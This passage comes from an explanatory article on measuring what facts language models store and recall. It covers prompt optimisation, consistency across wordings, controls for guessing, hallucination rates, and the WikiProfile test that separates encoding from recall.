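3. Compute the loss, which is the average of −log p over these facts. If the right answers to two questions have probabilities of 0.10 and 0.40, the loss is (2.30 + 0.92) / 2 = 1.61.
4. Calculate how a small change in each of the 5 × 768 = 3,840 numbers would affect the loss, and move each number slightly in the direction that lowers it. The model's own parameters stay fixed.
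5. Repeat with more facts. If the two probabilities rise to 0.20 and 0.50, the loss falls to 1.15. Zhong and colleagues used 800 training facts per relation, in batches of 16, and went through them ten times.
6. Stop adjusting the embeddings and use them to ask about the LAMA facts, none of which are among the training facts.

The best version of OptiPrompt started from LAMA's hand-written templates and scored 48.6%, which was 6.4 percentage points higher than AutoPrompt. But on the two relations about capitals, OptiPrompt scored 59.6%, lower than the plain templates' 68.0%. Both AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt require access to the model's internals, so testers cannot use them on a commercial model that they can reach only by sending it text.

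### Learning the answers instead of recalling them

The prompt's 3,840 adjustable numbers can themselves hold information, so Zhong and colleagues asked whether a trained prompt brings out facts stored in BERT or supplies answers learned from the training facts. A prompt can learn which answers are common for a relation, even though learning that Dante was born in Florence should not help anyone guess where John Donne was born.

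As a control, they trained prompts for a network with BERT's structure but random parameters, which cannot contain any facts. AutoPrompt got nothing right with this network, but OptiPrompt still got 19.9% of the answers right, nearly always by making it give the most common answer for the relation. With the real BERT, OptiPrompt got 50.8% right on the same questions, a slightly smaller set than the full T-REx.

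Subtracting 19.9 from 50.8 would not give the share of facts that BERT has stored, because BERT may also have stored many of the facts that the random network got right. The control can also miss prompts that push the model toward a common answer. AutoPrompt scored zero with the random network, but for six relations its prompts made the real BERT give the most common answer more than 95% of the time.

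Zhong and colleagues then divided the LAMA facts into easy and hard ones. A fact is easy if at least one of three models could predict it from the training facts alone. Two of these were versions of BERT, one with random parameters throughout and one with random embeddings only, which the researchers then trained on those facts. The third was a simple classifier that uses the words in the subject's name, and can learn, for instance, that BMW makes the BMW M Coupe. All other facts are hard. The smaller BERT's scores were:

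| Prompt | 10,546 easy facts | 23,493 hard facts | All 34,039 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA's template | 41.5% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
| Best single prompt from Jiang and colleagues | 47.0% | 25.6% | 34.1% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% | 42.2% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% | 48.6% |

AutoPrompt beat LAMA's templates by 26.7 points on the easy facts but by only 2.4 on the hard ones, so its higher total is weak evidence that BERT stores more than LAMA had shown. OptiPrompt gained 8.7 points on the hard facts, about 3.4 of them from questions about religion, citizenship and continent, where LAMA's templates do not make clear what kind of answer counts as correct. Learning the expected kind of answer is a legitimate way to bring out a stored fact. But Zhong and colleagues caution that some of the hard facts may still be predictable from the training facts by methods they did not try.

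A wrong answer to one template still does not show that the model lacks the fact, and the gains on the hard facts suggest that BERT had stored facts that LAMA's templates failed to retrieve. But a trained prompt's score is not a lower bound on what the model has stored, because some of the right answers may come from the prompt.

### How much answers vary with the wording

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether a model gives the same answer when only the wording changes. Their dataset, ParaRel, has 328 templates for 38 of LAMA's relations, two to 20 per relation. They took some from LAMA and from Jiang and colleagues, found others in Wikipedia and wrote the rest, and two more experts corrected the templates. Graduate students who saw a sample agreed in 95.5% of cases that the sentences were paraphrases.

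Consistency is the share of answer pairs that match, whether or not the answers are right. A question with n wordings gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If four wordings produce Florence, Florence, Florence and Rome, three of the six pairs match, so consistency is 50%. Elazar and colleagues measured it only on the 31 relations for which each subject has a single right answer. They also made the task easier by restricting the model's choices to objects that occur with the relation.

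The larger BERT had a consistency of 61.1%. It answered 48.1% of the questions correctly with LAMA's templates, 65.7% with at least one wording and 29.5% with every wording. It correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in ___" with Amsterdam, but it answered Madagascar for "Adriaan Pauw is native to ___" and Luxembourg for "Adriaan Pauw is a ___-born person". Consistency was 92% for "capital of" and 44% for "owned by".

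A model can also be consistently wrong. BERT named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger in all three published wordings, and a program that always gave the most common answer would be 100% consistent. For about a third of the facts, no wording produced the right answer, and Elazar and colleagues took this as evidence that BERT had not stored much of T-REx. This conclusion is more reasonable than it would be after a single failure, because they tried almost nine wordings per relation on average.

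Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, used far more wordings. For their dataset, MyriadLAMA, they wrote five templates for each of 41 relations, had GPT-4 rewrite each one 19 times and had people check the results. This gave them 100 templates per relation. They also varied the names of the subjects. In total there are about 6.5 million prompts for 24,643 questions, or roughly 263 per question. They tested the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 with and without four solved examples in the same wording as the question:

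| | Average over wordings | Best wording for each relation | At least one wording right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 34.3% | 71.0% | 87.6% |
| Four examples | 72.7% | 77.3% | 86.3% |

Without examples, the choice of wording could double the score, but with examples, the best wording was only 4.6 points better than the average one. Adding examples therefore removed much of the need to search for better templates. The last column warrants the same caution as the score for any of 40 prompts, since a model has hundreds of chances to guess each answer.

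MyriadLAMA's consistency scores look surprisingly low, partly because they count some pairs of right answers as inconsistent. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, tested with four examples on the five hand-written templates, got 82.1% of its answers right but had a consistency of only 46.4%. If each answer has an 82.1% chance of being right, both answers in a pair must be right at least 64.2% of the time, so at least 17.8% of pairs were two right answers that did not match. This can happen because MyriadLAMA accepts several names and objects for a question, such as "UK" and "Britain". A tester should count such pairs as consistent, or follow Elazar and colleagues and use only relations with one right answer.

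### Clear questions and newer models

These results come from BERT and from models released in 2024 or earlier. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 mostly newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They worded each question in two ways, one close to the source and one more natural. One natural version is "Which band was formed by Bobby Paterson with three guys from Friends Again?" (answer: Love and Money). The version closer to the source begins "What is the name of the band" and uses "former members" instead of "guys".

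Calderon and colleagues compared how many questions passed their 0.5 threshold with each wording. They tested direct and reverse questions, with and without a list of options, on each of 13 models with thinking on and off, for a total of 104 tests. After they corrected for the number of tests, none showed a significant difference between wordings.

This finding counts against the idea that current chat models generally do much worse when a question departs from the wording of its source. The researchers had also removed ambiguous questions, so it was clear whether the expected answer was "Christian" or "Christianity". Some of the large effects in earlier work may have come from unclear templates.

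However, the tests compare overall success rates and do not count how many facts a model gets right with one wording but wrong with the other. Suppose a model gets facts 1 to 70 right with one wording and facts 31 to 100 right with another. It scores 70% both times, but its result changes for 60 of the 100 facts. The tests could also have missed modest differences. If they treated the two sets of questions as independent samples, they could have missed a five-point gap in a single model.

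Both versions were also complete, carefully checked questions, so the result does not cover fill-in-the-blank sentences or bare list entries, the format on which one of the small models that Jang and colleagues trained failed. Calderon and colleagues cite several studies that found language models sensitive to wording. One clear question per fact may be enough to measure the overall score of a recent chat model, but a tester should try several questions before concluding that the model cannot recall a particular fact.

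### Choosing wordings and combining the results

The following procedure suits a test with one set of templates per relation:

1. **Write about five wordings.** Vary the sentence structure and include at least one direct question. Jiang and colleagues got the best results from simple averages with two to five prompts, and adding more did not always help. Ask a second person whether every wording really asks for the same fact, since "native to" is not quite the same as "born in".
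2. **Try them on about 20 facts and read the wrong answers.** Add missing spellings, plurals and alternative names to the answer key. Rewrite any wording that attracts the wrong kind of answer, such as a country where the key has a continent.
3. **Fix the wordings before the main test.** To pick the best one or to set weights, use separate facts, as Jiang and colleagues did. Choosing the best wording on the test facts themselves inflates the score. Give every model the same wordings and the same solved examples, if there are any.
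4. **Report more than one score.** The average over wordings is the best main result. The share of facts that the model gets right with every wording shows how reliable its recall is. The share that it gets right with at least one wording shows which facts may be stored but hard to recall, and it should always appear with the number of wordings tried. Consistency helps to tell a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer from one that gives a different answer each time.
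5. **Ask the questions without a real subject.** Zhao and colleagues replaced the subject with meaningless text such as "N/A". For the relation "instance of", the template "[O] contains [S] as one of its elements" then gave "science" a probability of 53%, compared with an average of 8% over all templates. If a wording produces the right answer without the subject, that answer is poor evidence of a stored fact.
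6. **Run extra controls on trained prompts.** Train prompts in the same way for a copy of the model with random parameters, and fit a simple classifier to the training facts. Then report separately the score on facts that neither of them can predict.

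## Ruling out guesses: why a right answer can overstate what is stored

A model can answer correctly without having stored the fact. Someone who has never heard of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti could guess from his name that he was Italian, and then name a large Italian city as his birthplace. Such guesses succeed often enough on many of LAMA's questions to change the score.

### The frequency baseline

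LAMA's frequency baseline ignores the subject and answers every question about a relation with the most common object for that relation in the test data. On T-REx it scores 22.0%, compared with 32.3% for the larger BERT. Because the baseline's answers are chosen from the test data, no other fixed answer for each relation could score higher.

The difference of 10.3 points is the smallest possible share of questions that BERT got right with an answer other than the most common one. The share is 10.3% only if BERT also got right every question that the baseline did. If BERT got all of those wrong, the share is 32.3%.

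A simple model of guessing gives an estimate of how much BERT had stored. Suppose a model has stored a share s of the facts and gives the most common answer whenever it doesn't know. If the stored facts are no more likely than the others to have the most common answer, then

score = s + (1 − s) × baseline

For BERT, this gives s = (32.3 − 22.0) / (100 − 22.0) = 13.2%, so more than half of its right answers would be guesses. The assumptions are only roughly true. BERT had no access to the frequencies of answers in the test, and it did better on objects that its training text mentioned often. The formula also counts a correct guess from the subject's name as knowledge.

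### Names that give away the answer

Nina Poerner, Ulli Waltinger and Hinrich Schütze built a version of LAMA without such questions, called LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names". They first removed every question whose subject contains the answer, such as which company makes the Apple Watch. They then removed questions about people whose names suggest the answer, as an Italian-sounding name suggests that its owner speaks Italian. To find these, they prompted BERT to predict where a first name or surname on its own is common, and checked whether the right answer was among its top predictions. BERT scored lower on the remaining questions than on the full set.

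This filter may remove facts that a model has stored. BERT, for example, may well have stored that Apple makes the Apple Watch. The LAMA-UHN score therefore measures how well a model does when the name doesn't help, not how much it has stored overall. A classifier trained on the words in subjects' names, like the one Zhong and colleagues used, can find giveaways that a fixed rule would miss.

### Making every answer equally common

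Guessing common answers stops paying off if all answers are equally common. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, collected new Wikidata facts for T-REx's 41 relations and grouped them by object. Within each relation they found the median group size, deleted the smaller groups and cut the larger ones down to the median. If Rome, Florence and Lucca had 90, 40 and 10 facts, Lucca would go, and Rome and Florence would keep 40 each. The result, WIKI-UNI, has about 70,000 facts. Cao and colleagues tested the larger BERT on both datasets, using LAMA's templates:

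| | T-REx | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions covered by the most common right answer | 22.0% | 1.7% |
| Questions covered by the five most common right answers | 48.0% | 7.8% |
| Questions to which BERT gave one of its five most common answers | 57.9% | 52.2% |
| BERT's P@1 | 30.4% | 16.5% |

(Their 30.4% for T-REx is slightly below the 32.3% in the original LAMA paper.)

The distribution of BERT's answers barely changed, although the right answers were now spread evenly. On WIKI-UNI, its five most common answers for a relation made up 52.2% of its answers, but no five answers can be right for more than 7.8% of the questions. BERT therefore wrongly gave one of its five most common answers to at least 44% of the questions. The correlation between how often BERT gave each answer on the two datasets was above 0.8 for more than half of the relations, whether the prompts were hand-written,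 mined or machine-generated.

Cao and colleagues conclude that earlier scores mainly measured how well a prompt happened to match the answers in the dataset. Their figures also fit a milder conclusion, that BERT stored a similar share of both datasets and scored lower on WIKI-UNI because most of its lucky guesses disappeared. A fixed answer scores 1.7% on WIKI-UNI and BERT scored almost ten times that, so it must have been using the subject. It beat the best fixed answer by 14.8 points on WIKI-UNI and by only 8.3 points on T-REx. The guessing formula gives s = 15.0% for WIKI-UNI and 10.7% for T-REx. Even these estimates may be too high, because balancing the answers does not stop BERT from guessing from names.

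### What the prompt contributes without a subject

To test what a prompt contributes by itself, Cao and colleagues hid the subject as well as the object, as in "___ was born in ___", and recorded the probabilities BERT assigned to words in the second blank. They compared these probabilities with how often BERT gave each answer on WIKI-UNI when the subjects were visible. The correlation was above 0.6 for more than half of the relations.

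They describe BERT's method as "guided guessing", in which the prompt largely fixes the likely answers and the subject moderately influences the choice. A correlation of 0.6 means that one set of figures accounts for about 36% of the variation in the other, so the wording had a strong influence in these relations but left room for the subject to matter.

If the prompt alone makes some answers likely, a tester can raise the score by finding a prompt that favours the answers in the test. Cao and colleagues checked for this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Let P(o) be the share of questions whose right answer is o, and Q(o) the probability that the model gives to o when it sees only the prompt. The divergence, summed over all possible answers, is

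D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(o) × log(P(o) / Q(o))

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical, and large if the prompt gives very little probability to answers that are common in the test. Swapping the two distributions gives a different number. Suppose half of the people in a test are citizens of France and half are citizens of Italy. If the prompt alone gives each country a probability of 0.4, the divergence is log(0.5 / 0.4) = 0.22, using natural logarithms. If it gives each country only 0.0005, the divergence is log(0.5 / 0.0005) = 6.9.

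Cao and colleagues found large differences between prompts for the same relation:

| Relation | Prompt | P@1 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | [S] is ___ citizen | 0.0% | 24.7 |
| Citizenship | [S] returned to ___ | 43.6% | 6.3 |
| Work location | [S] used to work in ___ | 11.0% | 19.1 |
| Work location | [S] was born in ___ | 40.3% | 2.2 |

For citizenship, the literal wording scores lower than "returned to". Like LAMA's religion template, it needs an adjective, but the answer key has a noun, so BERT scores zero no matter what it has stored. "Returned to" is usually followed by a place name, which makes countries much more likely. But people return to many places where they are not citizens, so Cao and colleagues see the higher score as a sign that the prompt fits the answer key, not that it draws out facts about citizenship better.

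Another of their experiments suggests that much of this gap comes from the form of the answer. Putting ten solved examples before the literal template raised the score by 43.4 points, almost exactly as much as using "returned to" did. Whenever BERT's answer went from wrong to right, it had also changed from the wrong type of answer to the right type. Neither result shows how many of the right answers were stored facts, because a model that always named the most common country would also get some of them right.

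The prompts for work location are better evidence of overfitting, which here means that a prompt suits the particular answers in a test. "Was born in" is about birthplace, yet it scored nearly four times as high as the literal wording. Its low divergence shows that the cities it makes likely closely match those in the answer key.

Across all 41 relations, LAMA's templates averaged 30.4% with a divergence of 12.3, while AutoPrompt's machine-generated prompts averaged 40.4% with a divergence of 10.3. A prompt can lower the divergence legitimately, by making the kind of answer clear, or by favouring the most common answers. Running both sets of prompts on a balanced dataset helps distinguish these causes, because favouring common answers gives no advantage there.

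### Adding "not"

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether BERT uses the whole sentence or mainly links the subject with a likely word. They negated LAMA's templates and questions, so that "Birds can ___" became "Birds cannot ___". A correct answer to one version should be wrong for the other.

The larger BERT completed both sentences with "fly", and its probability for "fly" rose from about 61% to about 74% when the sentence was negated. In T-REx, it gave the same first answer to the original and negated versions of 23% of the questions for one-to-one relations, 45% for many-to-one relations and 54% for many-to-many relations. BERT did handle some negations sensibly, answering "Toyota" for "Lexus is owned by ___" and "Ferrari" for "Lexus is not owned by ___".

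A model that fails this test may still have stored something specific about the subject. BERT completes "Platonism is not named after ___" with "Plato", which is wrong but reflects a real link between Platonism and Plato. The failure shows that a high probability for a word does not mean the model treats the completed sentence as true.

Kassner and Schütze also trained a smaller BERT from scratch on artificial sentences, half of them negated. If a subject was good, the text could contain both "x is good" and "x is not bad". For 30% of the subjects, they left out either the positive or the negated sentences. BERT reproduced about 90% of the sentences it had seen, but got only about 20% of the missing ones right. After further training to label sentences as true or false, it labelled new ones with 100% accuracy. Chat models learn from much more than plain text, so BERT's trouble with negation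 is a poor guide to how they will do.

### Adding a misleading word

Kassner and Schütze also put a wrong answer before the question, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". They call this a misprime, after the psychological technique of priming, in which one stimulus affects the response to the next. They used only questions that the larger BERT had answered correctly, so the losses below start from a score of 100%:

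| Text before "Munich is located in ___" | Loss, many-to-one T-REx relations | Loss, Google-RE birthplaces |
|---|---|---|
| A random word ("Dinosaurs?") | 22.1% | 11.7% |
| The answer to another question about the relation ("Somalia?") | 48.3% | 44.7% |
| An answer that BERT had ranked highly but well below the right one ("Prussia?") | 59.9% | 99.5% |
| The same word, then 20 neutral sentences | 41.2% | 98.4% |

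In one example, BERT gave Moscow a probability of about 30% as the birthplace of Anatoly Alexine. With "Kiev?" before the question, Moscow fell to about 0.2% and Kiev rose to nearly 100%. BERT lost almost all its correct birthplace answers this way, as we would expect if it only weakly preferred one city over several similar ones.

However, BERT also tends to copy words from nearby text, so a misprime could displace a fact it had stored. The layout of the text matters too. In *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020) added a passage about a different subject, with a different answer for the same relation. BERT's average score on LAMA fell by only 0.5 points when they marked the passage and the question as separate segments, but by 12.4 points when they ran the two together. An answer that survives a misprime is good evidence of a firm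 association, but one that changes could have been either a guess or a stored fact that was easily displaced.

### What solved examples add

Solved examples often raise cloze scores, but they may do so without helping the model retrieve more stored facts. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, each question came after ten random examples of the same relation, none of which had the right answer as its object. BERT's P@1 on T-REx rose from 30.4% to 36.2%. The examples changed 11.8% of the answers from wrong to right and 5.9% from right to wrong.

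To see where the gain came from, Cao and colleagues identified the type of answer each relation needs, such as a city or a country, by taking the narrowest Wikidata category that covered more than 80% of the relation's objects. Then they ranked the right answer only against other candidates of its type. If Florence comes fifth among all words but second among cities, its in-type rank is two. With examples, the in-type rank improved for 33.1% of the questions, stayed the same for 35.5% and got worse for 31.5%. This is about what we would expect if the examples had randomly shuffled the candidates within each type.

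The examples therefore helped BERT predict a city but did not help it choose the correct one. So a gain from examples should be attributed to a clearer question, unless the in-type rank also improves. For place of birth, where the template already made the type fairly clear, the examples lowered P@1 by 6.3 points.

Examples can also introduce a shortcut. Cao and colleagues noticed that for a few relations, including "part of" and "subclass of", the examples made BERT more likely to copy the answer from the subject's name. A tester who uses examples should therefore also filter out items whose subject name contains the answer.

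### What retrieved text adds

A passage from Wikipedia helps more than solved examples, mainly because it often contains the answer. Cao and colleagues gave BERT the first paragraph that a search system found for each question, and its score on T-REx rose from 30.4% to 41.4%. The whole gain came from paragraphs that stated the answer:

| Paragraph | Share of questions | P@1 without it | P@1 with it |
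|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the answer | 45.3% | 34.8% | 64.1% |
| Does not contain the answer | 54.7% | 25.4% | 23.3% |

Even with the answers blanked out, the overall score was still 35.7%, because the rest of the paragraph often gave them away. For example, a reader can infer Florence from a paragraph that calls Dante's birthplace "___, the capital of Tuscany". When BERT could restore the hidden word from the paragraph, the paragraph raised its score on the original question by 21.2 points, compared with 7.0 points when it could not.

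Petroni and colleagues had obtained nearly the same result in 2020 but interpreted it more favourably. With retrieved paragraphs, BERT's score on T-REx rose from 32.3% to 43.1%, compared with 25.8% for DrQA. With the Wikipedia passages that came with the LAMA facts, BERT reached 62.6%. They saw this as evidence that BERT can read and use a passage without any training for the task.

They also pointed out that BERT sometimes benefited from a related paragraph that did not state the answer. Such paragraphs changed its answer from wrong to right on 3.2% of the questions, but from right to wrong on 3.9%. For paragraphs that contained the answer, the figures were 14.0% and 2.4%. The two groups of researchers therefore largely agree on where the gain comes from. The score with retrieved text matters to a company that plans to connect a model to a search tool, but it greatly overstates the knowledge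 stored in the model's parameters.

### Chat models that can decline to answer

LAMA gives a model no way to decline a question, and Kassner and Schütze found no probability threshold that separated BERT's valid answers from its invalid answers to negated questions. Chat models can decline, which gives testers another way to detect guessing.

AA-Omniscience v1.1, the knowledge test from Artificial Analysis, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics. Another model grades each response as correct, incorrect, partially correct or not attempted. Artificial Analysis then calculates two separate rates:

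accuracy = correct / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The hallucination rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, instead of declining or giving a partial answer, out of all those it did not answer correctly.

Suppose two models have stored the answers to the same 50 of 100 questions. Model A guesses on the other 50 and gets five right, so its accuracy is 55% and its hallucination rate is 45 / 45 = 100%. Model B guesses on ten, gets one right and declines 40, so its accuracy is 51% and its hallucination rate is 9 / 49 = 18%. Judged by accuracy alone, model A would seem to know more. Artificial Analysis (2025) notes that a test with no penalty for wrong answers gives developers a reason to train models to attempt every question.

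Hallucination rates differed widely among leading models in late 2026. At the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, which implies that it got 22% of the questions wrong and had a hallucination rate of about 69%. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48. If its accuracy was near the 66% it reached at a slightly lower effort setting, its hallucination rate was about 50%.

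OpenAI's newest models also guess often. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 17, 2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Only Claude Fable 5.2 had higher accuracy than GPT-6.2 Astra.

These rates help to estimate how many right answers could have been guesses, but not which ones. If every wrong answer is a failed guess and one guess in ten succeeds, there is one lucky answer for every nine wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy would then include about 2.4 points from lucky answers and Gemini 4 Carbon's about 0.5, and removing them would reduce the gap between the models from nine points to about seven. Guessing at this rate would not explain Claude Fable 5.1's higher accuracy, although Gemini 4 Carbon may have declined some questions it could have answered. Some wrong answers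 are not guesses, since a model can learn a false statement from its training text.

A low hallucination rate is not evidence of knowledge either, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In September 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for a small model, MiniCPM5-1B. The rate can also fall sharply from one model to the next without a loss of accuracy. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which was no less accurate.

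### Controls for guessing

A tester who wants to count right answers as stored facts should first report the frequency baseline for each relation, then run as many of these controls as the model allows:

| Control | What to do | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subject | Replace the name with a blank or "N/A" and run every template again. | If the right answer still comes first, it is poor evidence of a stored fact. |
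| Balance the answers | Use the same number of questions for each possible answer within a relation. | Compare the model's lead over the frequency baseline before and after, because the raw score will fall even if the model has stored just as much. |
| Filter the names | Drop questions whose subject contains the answer, and those that the model can answer from a first name or surname alone. | Report the scores with and without the filter, since it also removes some facts that the model has stored. |
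| Negate the sentence | Add "not" to each template and count how often the first answer stays the same. | An unchanged answer suggests a link between words. It does not show that the model lacks the fact. |
| Allow the model to decline | Say that wrong answers cost points, and count correct, wrong and declined answers separately. Then repeat the test and tell the model to guess. | The extra right answers in the second run are a mix of lucky guesses and facts that the model had withheld. |

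## Telling a missing fact from one the model cannot recall

An ordinary test gives the same zero whether the model never stored a fact or stored it but failed to recall it. In February 2026, Calderon and colleagues introduced WikiProfile, a test meant to tell the two cases apart. It tests each fact in ten ways, some of which give the model much more help than others.

### Ten questions about one fact

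The facts come from the opening sections of Wikipedia pages, which most developers probably include in their training text. Calderon and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro select facts from 10,000 pages, write the questions and use Google Search to look for other valid answers. They dropped any fact that had an ambiguous question. They also checked by hand 237 facts on which four leading models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43. The final test has 2,150 facts.

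One of these is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again:

| Task | Questions | What the model sees | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the passage | 1 | The Wikipedia text up to "along with bassist" | Bobby Paterson |
| Question after the passage | 1 | The same text, then a question asking for the bassist | Bobby Paterson |
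| Direct question | 2 | Only a question asking which bassist helped to form Love and Money | Bobby Paterson |
| Reverse question | 2 | Only a question asking which band Paterson formed with the three others | Love and Money |
| Multiple choice | 4 | Each direct and reverse question with four options | As above |

Each model answers every question eight times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro grades the answers. GPT-5 also graded a sample of 4,160 answers, and its grades matched Gemini's for 98.2% of them.

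By the definitions given earlier, a model passes a question if it gets most of its gradable answers right, encodes a fact if it passes either passage task, and knows the fact if it passes all four direct and reverse questions. The multiple-choice questions affect neither label. Calderon and colleagues test for knowledge with thinking off and again with thinking on, which gives five profiles. These are the results for two leading models of late 2025 and for the largest of Google's open Gemma 3 models:

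| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Either | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |

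By these definitions, Gemini 3 Pro encodes 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encodes 95%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro fails to recall 26% of all the facts despite encoding them, and GPT-5 fails to recall 34%. Thinking recovers more than half of these. Across the models trained to think, it recovers 40% to 65% of the facts that are encoded but not directly known.

Calderon and colleagues also conclude that larger models store more without necessarily recalling better, but the larger Gemma 3 models are better at both. Between the models with one billion and 27 billion parameters, encoding failures fall from 85% to 23% of all facts, and recall failures fall from 91% to 41% of the encoded facts. Recall failures rise from 13% to 32% of all facts because a model that stores more facts has more that it can fail to recall.

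### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

Passing one of two tasks is easier than passing all of four, so a gap between encoding and knowing would appear even if the passage made no difference. A model that passes each question with probability 0.9, independently of the others, would appear to encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts and to know 0.9⁴ = 66%. GPT-5's figures, 95% and 62%, are not far from these.

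In practice, a model's answers to the questions about Love and Money are correlated, because they all depend on the same fact. A model trained on a lot of text about the band will tend to pass them all, while one trained on none will tend to fail them all. The two direct questions are especially linked, since they have the same answer and the researchers found no significant effect of wording. In the extreme case, where a model passes every question for 90% of the facts and none for the other 10%, both scores are 90% and the definitions create no gap between them.

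Of the facts it encodes, GPT-5 passes both direct questions for 82.9% and both reverse questions for 74.0%. It would pass all four for about 61% if success in one direction had no bearing on success in the other, and for 74% if it passed the direct questions for every fact whose reverse questions it passed. The actual figure, inferred from the profiles, is about 65%, so the two directions are only loosely linked. For someone who needs only direct answers, GPT-5 fails to recall about 17% of the facts it encodes, compared with about 35% when both directions are required.

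Even the 17% comes from requiring two passes out of two, when one out of two is enough for encoding. A tester can avoid this problem by comparing pass rates for the same question asked directly and asked after the passage. Only the passage differs, so any difference in pass rates must come from it.

Some of the paper's findings don't depend on the uneven definitions. The comparisons between direct and reverse questions, and between thinking off and thinking on, each apply the same rule to both sides. With thinking on, GPT-5's share of known facts rises from 62% to 84%. The leading models also still encoded nearly all the facts when Calderon and colleagues raised the encoding threshold from 0.5 to 0.99, which required all the gradable answers to one of the passage tasks to be right.

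### Whether the passage gives the answer away

The passages have a median length of 100 words, and a model might infer the missing name from them without having stored it. The test would then wrongly count the fact as encoded and, if the model failed the direct question, classify the error as a recall failure.

Calderon and colleagues kept the answer out of the passage and tested the models with thinking turned off. They also told Gemini to reject answers that are easy to guess, such as South Africa as the country of an airline based in Johannesburg. The smallest Gemma 3 model encodes only 14.3% of the facts, so most answers are not obvious from the text alone.

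However, a larger model is better at drawing inferences, and the instructions could have been stricter. One of their examples of an excellent choice was "tennis player", after a text that introduces Liam Broady as a British professional. A model could guess that from a short list of sports.

The formula for guessing in the discussion of the frequency baseline shows how far inference could raise GPT-5's score above the share of facts it has stored. If GPT-5 could infer 30% of the answers it had not stored, its score of 95.3% would mean that it had stored 93.3%. If it could infer 70%, it would have stored 84.3%. Only a very high rate of inference would overturn the conclusion that GPT-5 stores most of these facts, though any particular correct answer could still be a guess. To estimate the rate, a tester can write passages in the same style about invented people, or about events after the model's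 training ended. The model cannot have stored those answers, so its score on them shows how often it can infer one.

### Rare facts

Language models do worse on facts about obscure subjects, and researchers have usually attributed this to limited storage. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded and 63.3% of the rare ones it had encoded, a gap of 21 points. The recall gap was also much larger than the encoding gap in nine of the other 12 models, the exceptions being the three smaller Gemma models.

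The uneven definitions exaggerate this contrast. If a model passed each question independently, with a probability of 0.95 for popular facts and 0.85 for rare ones, the gap would be 2 points for encoding and 29 points for recall, although the underlying difference was the same. In relative terms, Gemini 3 Pro's results show the opposite, with a larger gap for encoding than for recall. Rare facts were 11 times as likely as popular ones to be missing, but only 2.4 times as likely to be unrecallable once encoded.

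Still, this model can produce most of the rare facts it gets wrong if given the right context. Out of 100 rare facts, it fails to encode about 5 or 6, and it encodes but fails to recall about 35. Thinking also helps more with rare facts, raising recall by 20 points, compared with 11 for popular ones. It is therefore worth asking a leading model again with thinking on before concluding that it lacks an obscure fact from Wikipedia. The same may not hold for obscure facts from elsewhere, because even the least visited Wikipedia page is a prominent source in most training text.

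### The reversal curse

Language models trained on statements of the form "A is B" have trouble with questions that start from B, a problem Berglund and colleagues named the "reversal curse" in 2023. The direction of training may be part of the explanation. A left-to-right model trained on "Love and Money's bassist was Bobby Paterson" learns to make "Bobby Paterson" more probable after the band's name, but that step does not directly make the band's name more probable after "Bobby Paterson".

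On WikiProfile, GPT-5's recall was 9 points lower for reverse questions than for direct ones. Recall was still lower for reverse questions when Calderon and colleagues included facts that the models had not encoded, and when they compared only questions with the same type of answer, such as a person or a place. The larger models failed only the reverse questions for about 40% to 50% of the facts they did not know.

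When the models chose from four options, nine of the 13 did better on reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well in both directions. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have stored a link that works in both directions, and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

Their result shows that the fact is not missing, but it is weaker evidence of a two-way link. With "Love and Money" among the options, the model can go from the band to its bassist, the direction it learned, and check whether the name matches. Some options are also easy to rule out. For the question about Paterson's band, one wrong option is Friends Again, which is identified in the question as the other musicians' former band.

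Thinking may work in a similar way, by letting the model write down candidates and check each one. It raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, narrowing the gap between them from 9 points to 2. If thinking recovers the answer, whether the link runs both ways matters little to the user.

### Answers that a model recognises but never writes

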